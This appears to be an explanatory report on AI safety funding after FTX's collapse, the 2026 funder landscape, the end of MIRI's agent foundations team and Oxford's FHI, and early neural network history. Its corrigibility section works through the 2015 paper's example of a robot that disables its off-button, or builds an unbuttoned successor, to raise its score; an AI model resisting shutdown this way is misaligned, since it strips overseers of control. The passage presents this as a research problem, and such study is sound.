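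Estimates of what AI safety lost differ widely, mainly because of one investment. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organizations. Of this, $500 million bought shares in Anthropic. A company does not have to repay an investor who goes bankrupt, so Anthropic kept the cash and the managers winding up FTX took over the shares. In 2024 they sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, which helped repay FTX's customers, according to a New York Times report in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). The nonprofits and academics who shared the remaining $30 million or so were the ones at risk.

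### Unpaid grants

The fund's staff resigned on November 11, 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund probably could not honor many of its commitments. *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) put the fund's pledges at $160 million across all causes.

Korbinian Kettnaker had begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October. The fund had promised him $158,000 but had not yet paid it. Howcroft reports that Kettnaker's college gave him until January 31 to find another source, and that he asked to suspend his place for the rest of the academic year and left the next day. He needed about £45,000 a year, a small sum for any of the field's main donors. He was in much the same position as the junior biologists in Tham and colleagues' study whose labs relied on a single grant.

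Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and more than $13 million in total for university projects. These figures include funding for causes other than AI.

Open Philanthropy invited affected FTX grantees to apply for replacement funding if they worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the part of effective altruism concerned with the long-term future. Its staff said they would consider the value of continuity but guaranteed nothing, and warned that many applicants might be rejected because the foundation was raising its standards for all such grants. They put urgent cases first and aimed to answer most others within six weeks. The biomedical evidence suggests that junior staff start leaving sooner than that. Open Philanthropy eventually recorded $753,162 for the career plans of individual FTX grantees, which excludes its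 grants to organizations.

Organizations with several donors were in a much better position. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded before he joined the US center, received $1.25 million from FTX earlier in 2022. According to its statement *Funding from FTX* (2022), it had spent little of the money and other supporters were willing to fill the gap, so it set aside the full amount for FTX's customers and creditors. Open Philanthropy's grant list, *Alignment Research Center*, shows a two-year grant of $1.25 million for general support in November 2022. The identical amount suggests that this grant replaced the FTX money, although Open Philanthropy did not say so. The Alignment Research Center's model-testing team later became METR, now a leading independent evaluator of AI models.

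### Money the grantees had already received

When NSF cancels a grant, researchers can normally keep what it has already paid them for completed work, but FTX's grantees could lose that money too. American bankruptcy law lets a court order people to return payments they received shortly before a bankruptcy so that the money can go to creditors. In February 2023, FTX's new managers asked recipients of its money to return it by the end of the month and said they might sue.

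FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and tried to recover the largest first. A court-appointed examiner, quoted by Molly in *FTX Examiner Report*, found that they had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without litigation. That total covers every cause FTX supported. The two Effective Ventures charities, which ran several effective altruism projects, repaid $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX in 2022, according to their *EV updates*. BERI, a nonprofit that helps university groups working on catastrophic risks, also returned all its FTX money.

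For two years after FTX collapsed, grantees might have had to repay their grants, so careful ones could not safely spend the money they still held. In October 2023, FTX sought a subpoena for information about at least $6.5 million it had paid to the Center for AI Safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The deadline for new claims did not pass until November 2024, as *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains.

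The projects that closed are hard to count, because a project that loses a promised grant may never start and so leave no record. One that clearly did close was a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI safety and related causes, which Lightcone Infrastructure ran until March 2023. FTX had been one of Lightcone's main funders in 2022, according to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*. But in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, gave a different reason for the closure. He had already begun to doubt that the community using the office was on course to solve the problems it cared about, and FTX's collapse made him trust that community less.

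Fewer people were willing to fund individuals and new projects. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that the collapse reduced expected funding across effective altruism's causes by several hundred million dollars a year. In September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialized in small grants, still expected a shortfall of $450,000 a month.

The field as a whole kept growing after 2022, but this is only weak evidence that it can withstand the loss of a major donor, because it might have shrunk without the public interest that followed ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and that interest brought in new staff and money.

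### The funders in late 2026

By November 2026, private donors expected to give AI safety many times what the Future Fund had ever paid. Manifund, a platform for small grants, lists 13 funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
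| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1,852 million** |

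Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the total in 2025 (409 ÷ 566) and would provide 54% in 2026 (1,000 ÷ 1,852). Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each funder's share. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. On these figures, that number rises from 1.8 in 2025 to 3.0 in 2026. The field is becoming less dependent on one funder, but its funding is still far more concentrated than it would be if the 13 listed funders gave equal amounts.

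The totals count some money twice, since Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders. In 2026 Moskovitz also began donating directly to SFF. He is providing $29 million of its main round, and Tallinn is providing $34 million. Both men support Lightcone Commons, a new system in which a panel of evaluators advises several donors. Moskovitz therefore influences more of the field's money than his foundation's share suggests. In 2025, however, Coefficient directed more than $200 million, across all its causes, from donors other than his family's foundation.

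Coefficient's planned $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, including engineered pandemics. If $600 million of it went to AI and every other funder met its target, Coefficient's share would be 41%. If all $1 billion went to AI but the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing, the share would be 62%.

Plans for 2026 have also changed quickly. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million from Longview and $30 million from SFF. In March, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because it might focus more on creating organizations that could use funding later. Its public database showed about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two relevant funds. Manifund lists three more commitments, totaling at least $240 million, that are missing from the database. The visible total is therefore a little over half of the plan.

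The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain. The foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, reported in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". The term covers model safety, biological and computer security, and AI's effects on young people. By November the foundation had not published a list of these grants, and researchers had no way to apply.

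Some funders also have very few staff. Manifund estimates that 75 people work on AI at Coefficient, but about one works at the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which helps fund UK AISI's Alignment Project. If that person fell ill, $40 million in grants could be delayed. At Schmidt Sciences, the head of the AI safety program left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. By November, Schmidt had not announced the winners of any of its three 2026 calls for safety research, although it had promised decisions on two by summer.

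### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 after making more than 820 grants in nine years. It had given away $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. Its managers partly blamed the difficulty of funding individuals, companies and policy-related work from within their parent institution. They set aside about $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million for existing applicants and related projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Several managers planned to continue making grants part-time elsewhere.

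BlueDot, which began by running courses, now makes many of the small grants. By November 1 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, almost all of them in 2026. It took an average of five days to decide on its smallest grants and 12 days to decide on grants for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity, so a researcher who lost a salary might get some money within a month. But Coefficient provided more than a third of the $71 million BlueDot has raised, and in September it transferred its career-transition program to BlueDot. If Coefficient cut its spending, some of the fastest emergency funding could disappear too.

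Longer-term funding is harder to find. The Future of Life Institute, which awarded students five years of funding in 2022, has stopped accepting new applicants to its doctoral fellowship while it reconsiders the program. Small, quick grants are becoming available for more specialized subjects, such as the Corrigibility Research Fund's grants for work on AI systems that accept correction, but they cannot pay for a whole doctorate.

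### OpenAI's promise of computing power

AI companies' commitments to safety research can be short-lived. In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Leike and Sutskever that was supposed to reach its goal within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company bought more computers. If total computing power had doubled every year, the share would have fallen from 20% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 and 2.5% in 2026.

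The team's best-known experiment, published in December 2023, trained GPT-4 on answers from a small model at about the level of GPT-2, including the small model's mistakes. On language tasks GPT-4 did much better than the small model, often reaching about the level of GPT-3.5 when the researchers also trained it to be more confident in its own answers. This suggested that people might be able to train systems more capable than themselves, although the method worked poorly on some tasks. The lead author, Collin Burns, later spent four days as director of the US center.

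The team lasted ten months, until May 2024. When Leike resigned, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests and never provided the promised 20%. The researchers had no practical way to enforce the promise.

Joint funding from companies has not been much steadier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, created an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in October 2023. Manifund reports that the fund named no new grantees in 2026, the year politicians returned to AI safety, and seems to be winding down.

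### New money from Anthropic

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. They could become some of the field's largest donors, but the pledge does not commit any particular amount to AI safety or set a date for grants, so researchers cannot yet rely on it to hire staff.

The pledges would also make the field more dependent on how well AI companies do. Much of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is already a stake in OpenAI. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences and the Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic. A crash in the value of AI companies could hurt several funders on Manifund's list at once and force the companies to cut their own safety teams. The Future Fund had a similar weakness because its money came from the owner of one young company.

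### Who chooses the questions

Dependence on a few donors is open to objection even when their money is secure. In December 2022 the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and encouraging a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Kahn noted that many AI ethics researchers wanted money and talent to go toward addressing the harms of existing systems, such as discrimination, instead of speculative threats.

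Donors influence which work gets done. In early 2025 Coefficient Giving published a detailed call for technical research on several directions it considered important. Researchers whose questions were in the call had a much better chance of support than others. Coefficient's technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. It credits the call for part of the increase, and warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

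Lightcone's experience suggests that a major donor can also overrule specialists. Lightcone runs LessWrong, a website where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Lightcone said it could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, although it understood that most of the foundation's AI safety staff thought the site well worth funding. Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, attributes the decision to Moskovitz's concern for his reputation and guesses that FTX's collapse prompted it. This is mostly Lightcone's account. Moskovitz has since agreed to give money through Lightcone Commons, though almost all of it goes to other groups.

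One answer to the objection is that researchers can apply to funds with different priorities. Tallinn, for example, wants SFF to support restrictions on AI such as liability laws, speed limits and off-switches. SFF's advisers can also change where its money goes. In 2026 they recommended $31 million for one of its three tracks, for which SFF had estimated $2 million to $4 million. But Moskovitz and Tallinn now finance both SFF and Lightcone Commons, so a researcher whom both men distrust has fewer alternatives than there are funds. SFF also showed in October 2026 that it would withdraw a recommended grant because it objected to the recipient's public statements.

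Another answer is to refuse industry money. The Astralis Foundation takes none from major AI companies or their employees, and it reports well over a dozen donors, none dominant. This makes it easier for Astralis to support work that companies dislike, such as oversight of AI companies, which it is considering funding. But the rule would presumably exclude donations from the Anthropic founders while they work there. Even if Astralis reaches its target of about $100 million, it will provide only about 5% of the listed money for 2026.

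Coefficient has tried to remove a different conflict of interest. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, it and the foundation run by Moskovitz and Tuna would keep no shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would donate them to the Against Malaria Foundation. The charity could receive hundreds of millions of dollars' worth by the end of 2027, according to Manifund. Coefficient can then pay for research on AI policy without profiting if the policy helps those companies. The rule does not cover donors' personal shares, and the same staff still decide which research to support.

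None of these measures would do much for the research on present harms that Gebru favors in her critique. Public funding did not protect that research in 2025 either, but legislators can at least question officials in public about funding decisions, while private donors seldom have to explain why they gave a subject nothing.

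## MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, two early institutes that stopped research

Two of the oldest AI safety institutes stopped most or all of their research in 2024, for reasons other than a lack of money. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University closed on April 16. Its staff wanted to continue, but Oxford had stopped them from hiring and raising money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, parted with its team of theorists at the end of June because its leaders no longer believed that the research would produce results in time.

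### Agent foundations and the off-button

MIRI made "agent foundations" its main subject in 2013. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, a discussion among researchers, describes it as conceptual and formal work toward understanding agency, intelligent behavior and alignment. Researchers in the field use logic, probability and decision theory to work out how a system that pursues goals would behave, usually without experimenting on any particular AI model. They want AI developers to be able to reason about systems far more capable than people in the way an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand in a storm worse than any on record.

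One of the field's problems is corrigibility, or how to build an agent that does not resist correction. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Stuart Armstrong of FHI described it in *Corrigibility* (2015). Suppose a robot gets 10 points for finishing a job and always takes the action with the highest expected score. There is a 30% chance that its owner will press the off-button first, leaving it with no points. The robot loses 1 point if it disables the button, but it does so anyway because its expected score rises from 7 to 9.

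| Points for shutting down | Score if it leaves the button alone | Score if it disables the button | Score if it presses the button itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 12 | 10.6 | 9 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

If the designers give no points for shutting down, the robot disables the button, because a certain 9 points is worth more than a 70% chance of 10. If they offer 12 points, it switches itself off at once. At exactly 10 points, it gains nothing by interfering with the button but has no reason to maintain it either. If the button broke and the robot would lose 1 point by repairing it, the robot would leave it broken, and it might build a second robot without a button. The 2015 paper examined proposals of this kind and found none that met all of its requirements.

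### Why MIRI turned away from research

MIRI has changed direction several times. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that a more intelligent system would be more moral. He came to think he was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In 2017 it began a new research program that relied more on engineering. In a January strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that by December 2020 Soares thought this program had "largely failed". MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size for the next two years and did not try to expand it.

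MIRI could have afforded to continue its research. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and it dropped its plan for a formal fundraiser. But its leaders considered it very unlikely that alignment research, at MIRI or anywhere else, would succeed soon enough. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast put artificial general intelligence nine years away.

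Meanwhile, politicians had begun to listen. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and the article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Later that year Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive around that time, attended a Senate forum that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. In October MIRI announced that technical research was no longer its top priority. It now wanted governments to agree to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI or, failing that, to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down dangerous projects later.

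The new political interest only partly explains the change, since MIRI had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020, more than two years before governments took much notice. Its January 2024 update attributes the change to less hope of a technical solution and more hope of persuading people. Without the second reason, MIRI would probably have kept looking for a better research plan, as it had in 2021 and 2022, and might have kept its theorists while it looked. Policy attention can therefore harm a research agenda, even without hostile policy or a loss of funds, by giving researchers something else to do that seems more urgent.

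Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a note to the update, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the medium and long term. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and thought convincing scientists and AI companies was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within three years.

MIRI considered giving the agent foundations team a different focus, or becoming its fiscal sponsor so that the theorists could use MIRI's nonprofit status while raising their own money. It decided against both, according to its newsletter. One reader objected that a pause in AI development is only useful if somebody does the necessary research during it, so an organization campaigning for a pause should want that research to continue. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did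 not have enough hope for agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. MIRI also kept a technical governance team, which researches questions such as how governments could enforce a halt.

### Oxford's freeze on FHI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study the largest questions about humanity's future. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, FHI's first funding was a small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave to Oxford, and it paid for a few people for three years. Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers, recalls in FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that with only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, FHI had to chase academic grants and sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay its bills. It also had to write papers that other academics would recognize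 as philosophy or science, and it produced 40 journal articles in its first 20 months.

Private donors later relieved much of this pressure. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given FHI more than $20 million, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. Bostrom's researchers did not have to teach, and over time they worried less about publishing in journals. But the philosophy faculty that housed FHI judged people by their journal articles, so the donations that gave FHI intellectual freedom also gave it less reason to produce the work the faculty valued. FHI eventually grew larger than the faculty, and most of its staff were not philosophers.

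In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, according to the closing statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*.

Former staff told Ough that they believed the freeze was meant to throttle their work. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* reproduces a passage from the final report that describes a "gradual suffocation". Staff invented a joke unit of effort, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing the 308 emails it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account. Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit ran a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI and wanted to expand it worldwide. A donor offered to pay, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have spent some of it on outside software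 engineers, and the expansion never happened.

Oxford has never publicly given its reasons for the closure. In a statement quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the university called it a difficult decision, thanked the researchers and said it expected people elsewhere in the university to continue similar work. The faculty's chair, Chris Timpson, declined to speak to Ough. The best evidence for the faculty's side therefore comes from people who worked at FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former member, wrote that FHI had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Its staff traveled without filing risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's email system. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges.

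Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built FHI's program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but complained that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but had set FHI back about a year administratively.

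Both accounts can be true. FHI seems to have been careless about its obligations to Oxford, and its staff's complaints about delay are specific enough to be credible. But forgotten phone bills are a poor reason to close an institute with willing donors, and without Oxford's explanation outsiders cannot tell what else mattered. The dispute shows how little a donor can do when a university controls hiring. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff said the university took this badly. Bostrom now wishes he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020. Its staff could then have looked for a new host instead of spending more than three years unable to recruit.

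### Where FHI's people and questions went

According to Sandberg, FHI would find a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract good people to it and then let others take over. AI safety went through these stages after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on catastrophic risks. Its chapter on AI kept growing and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller.

Many people had therefore left FHI before it closed. After leaving, Jan Leike, later a leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. Katja Grace and others at FHI began the project that became AI Impacts, which surveys experts on the future of AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI also started at FHI and became independent, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*.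 FHI's closure ended none of this work. The more serious loss was a place where newcomers could spend a year or two on a question that did not yet belong to any discipline. They had already lost that opportunity in 2020, when the freeze stopped FHI from taking on new research scholars.

### Two years without a home for agent foundations

MIRI's theorists had no successor organization to join. Abram Demski had been out of a job for just over a month when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024. He had spent much of his research time that year discussing the team's future and then applying for jobs and grants. He had not found a grant, so he invited readers to support him through Patreon, a website for monthly donations.

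Several people inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue his research, and he did. He mainly studies the conditions under which an AI system that can rewrite itself or build a successor will preserve the properties that made it safe. The robot in the earlier example would fail to preserve them if it built a second robot without an off-button.

The September 2025 headcount listed only three active groups devoted to agent foundations, with about eight people in total, and put MIRI's former team at ten. It left out Demski, who had no employer, so the number of researchers probably fell by less than the number of positions.

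Some of the team joined Resolution, a new nonprofit, in 2026. Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Jeremy Gillen formed an agent foundations group there to work in the spirit of the old MIRI team. Resolution's founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, an interpretability group, so private money had also drawn researchers out of a government institute. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million of the grant is firm and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. By comparison, MIRI spent $5.6 million in 2024. The agent foundations group will get only part of the new money, but its members no longer have to raise their own salaries.

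In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that work to delay it should generally come first. MIRI's leaders held much the same view when they ended their support. Gillen continues because efforts to delay superintelligence might succeed, and the field would then need the theory. Resolution also hopes that AI can speed up the research, since it considers the best models capable of real theoretical progress, though Gillen is unsure how much they will help.

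Other funders probably would not have rescued the team. *AFFINE*, a retrospective by the organizers of a program of the same name for slower, more basic alignment research, argues that funders favor work whose value is easy to see and that most training programs expect results within months. The organizers have an interest in saying so, but Demski's search for money fits their account.

### Corrigibility after MIRI

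Corrigibility has attracted more interest than the rest of agent foundations. The Corrigibility Research Fund (2026) aimed to award at least $200,000 in grants and prizes that year. Peter McCluskey, a longtime donor to alignment research, provided its initial money. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, runs it as a volunteer, and current MIRI staff cannot receive its money. Harms complains that nearly all AI safety funding goes to evaluation, interpretability and ways of controlling AI systems, leaving little for alignment itself.

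More than 100 people or groups applied to the Corrigibility Research Fund's first round, which closed in August. They asked for about $2.5 million, and the fund gave eight of them a total of $132,000, in grants of $1,500 to $35,000. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* explains that Harms at first considered about three-quarters of the applications unpromising, so these figures exaggerate the shortage of money. About 25 applications were promising, three times as many as he could fund. By the end of September, the fund had also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work, according to Manifund.

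The grants continue MIRI's work on corrigibility, but mostly with different methods. Five of the eight pay for people to train, test or look inside language models. The largest went to Ian Kahn, who is building a set of tests for corrigible behavior and will try to train models whose only goal is corrigibility. Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu, a philosophy graduate and an economist, will attempt a formal definition with machine-checked proofs, which is closer to MIRI's old approach. The fund's rules encourage the shift toward experiments. Harms wants results that can influence the systems companies build, and warns that very esoteric theory is unlikely to get a grant.

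The companies have taken up the question too. Harms notes that Anthropic's document on how its models should behave uses "corrigibility" or a variant sixteen times. A few theorists described the problem for an imaginary agent in 2015, and a company now considers it when designing a commercial product, though MIRI no longer pays a team to solve it.

### How much depends on the founders

Both institutes relied heavily on a few people. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up MIRI's agent foundations team and backed it internally, and the team lost its place there once they gave up hope in the work. Soon after the split, a supporter who was helping the theorists find a new legal sponsor reported that they had not yet settled on a leadership structure or an agenda. Bostrom directed FHI throughout its existence, and his lack of interest in administration hurt its relations with Oxford.

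The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied a more drastic version of this problem in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). Among almost 13,000 leading American life scientists, they identified 452 who had died while still active in research. They grouped papers on closely related topics into small subfields and compared the subfields of scientists who died with those of similar scientists who lived.

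After a dominant scientist died, their former co-authors published much less in the subfield. Researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more, and within roughly five years they had made up for the co-authors' decline. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders apparently hesitate to challenge a dominant scientist who is still alive. They were also less likely to enter the subfield when the dead scientist's allies had influence over journals and grants. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found a lasting 5 to 8% fall in the co-authors' quality-adjusted output.

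A field can thus lose its leader and the leader's circle and still do well, possibly with better ideas. The newcomers working on corrigibility, who include a physician and a robotics entrepreneur, look a little like the outsiders in the study. But Harms set out to bring newcomers into the field, so their arrival is only weak evidence that MIRI's departure made room for them.

Soares, Yudkowsky and Bostrom are also still alive. A scientist's death doesn't suggest that their subfield is hopeless. MIRI's leaders, however, publicly explained why they expected alignment research to fail, and a student who respects them may choose another subject. FHI's staff did not discourage students in this way, and researchers elsewhere were already working on its best-known subjects.

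The largest difference is money. When a prominent biologist dies, the university can fill the post and the government can give the grant money to somebody else in the field. MIRI kept its reserves and spent them on other work. Agent foundations had few university posts and no regular public grants to attract outsiders, so for two years it depended mostly on a few former employees willing to continue without a salary. They now have a new employer, but it has only one funder.

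## Neural network research from 1969 to 2012

Researchers on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, were outsiders in AI for most of the period from the late 1960s to 2012, far longer than the two years MIRI's theorists went without a research home. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, the sociologist Olazaran (1991) interviewed researchers and former grant officials. Their accounts suggest that much of the funding had gone before 1969 and that the research never stopped. This contradicts the usual story, in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proved in 1969 that neural networks were a dead end, funders withdrew, and research stopped until the 1980s.

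### What Minsky and Papert proved

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple model of a nerve cell, in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). It multiplies each input by a numerical weight and adds up the results. If the sum exceeds a threshold *t*, the output is 1, and otherwise it is 0. With two inputs:

output = 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *t*, otherwise 0

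The machine learns its weights from examples instead of having them programmed. After each wrong answer, a learning rule adjusts the weights slightly toward producing the right one. If any set of weights gives the right answer for every example, the rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

For some tasks no such weights exist. The "exclusive or" function, XOR, is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron that computed it would have to meet four conditions:

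- With both inputs 0, the output is 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only the first input 1, the output is 1, so *w*₁ > *t*.
- With only the second input 1, the output is 1, so *w*₂ > *t*.
- With both inputs 1, the output is 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Because *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the last condition.

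An extra layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and an output unit subtracts the second result from the first.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | At least one is 1 | Both are 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) covered much more than XOR. Rosenblatt's machines had a layer of fixed units, each connected to part of an image, and adjustable weights only above that layer. Such a machine can compute XOR if one fixed unit receives both inputs. XOR is the two-dot version of deciding whether the number of black dots in an image is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that, to do this for a larger image, the machine needs at least one fixed unit connected to every dot. They found a similar limit for deciding whether a shape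 is all in one piece. An ordinary computer can do both tasks easily by going through the dots in turn.

The proofs apply to machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for networks with more layers, and they invited others to confirm or reject it. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that they had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the finished machine. But nobody yet had a good way to train multilayer networks. The perceptron's learning rule could not identify which units in the middle layers had caused a wrong answer.

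### The money had started to go earlier

Three American groups led the field in the early 1960s, and two of them left before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had trouble with its larger machines, so it dropped its original research question and applied its learning method to telephone and antenna engineering, where it worked well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran out of funding for its neural network machine in 1966 and switched to robotics. Its researchers kept their jobs but gave up both their method and their original question.

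Minsky and Papert's arguments had been circulating since the mid-1960s, so their critique may have hastened these departures even though the book could not have. Minsky and Papert later said they were motivated partly by a belief that funding and effort were being wasted on misleading attempts to apply neural networks.

The biggest funder of American AI research, the Pentagon's DARPA (then called ARPA), already favored symbolic AI, in which programmers represent knowledge as symbols and write rules for manipulating them. DARPA paid for about three-quarters of the country's AI research between 1964 and 1974. Marvin Denicoff, who managed grants at ONR, told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 when DARPA could pay hundreds of thousands, or even millions. According to Denicoff, Rosenblatt tried to get larger sums and failed "well before" 1969 because he was offering science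 rather than a practical payoff. DARPA's favored centers also had the best computers, which suited symbolic programs much better than neural networks.

The Mansfield Amendment, attached to the Pentagon's budget for 1970, made matters worse by restricting military funding to research with direct military relevance. At a memorial for Rosenblatt in 1971, a Cornell colleague called him a victim of the amendment and said that grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year had "melted like summer snow". That is far more than a typical ONR grant, so the figure may include funding for Rosenblatt's other research, or the colleague may have exaggerated. The amendment can explain Rosenblatt's lack of funding in his last year or two, but not his failure to attract large grants in the mid-1960s. It also applied to symbolic AI, so it cannot explain why DARPA preferred symbolic AI to neural networks.

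Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday. He had been building Tobermory, a roomful of equipment intended to see, hear and speak. His group had been the last of the three still working on perceptrons.

More money might not have changed much. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Denicoff was also skeptical, because he had heard many researchers claim that another year and a million dollars more would have been enough.

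### The Lighthill report

Histories of AI often add a British cause. In 1971 Brian Flowers, head of Britain's Science Research Council, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. McCarthy writes in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council wanted help deciding on requests for AI funding. Lighthill had never worked in the field, and in the *Lighthill Report* (1972) he promised only a lay person's view after two months of reading the literature. He charged £491.40 for 39 days' work.

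Lighthill divided AI into automation, computer studies of the brain, and general work on intelligent robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he found that automation had produced tangible gains and that computers had helped psychology and neurology, but he was dismissive of AI research for its own sake. After the council published the report in 1973, British AI lost funding, particularly for robotics, and cuts to American robotics followed. These periods of reduced funding and interest later became known as "AI winters".

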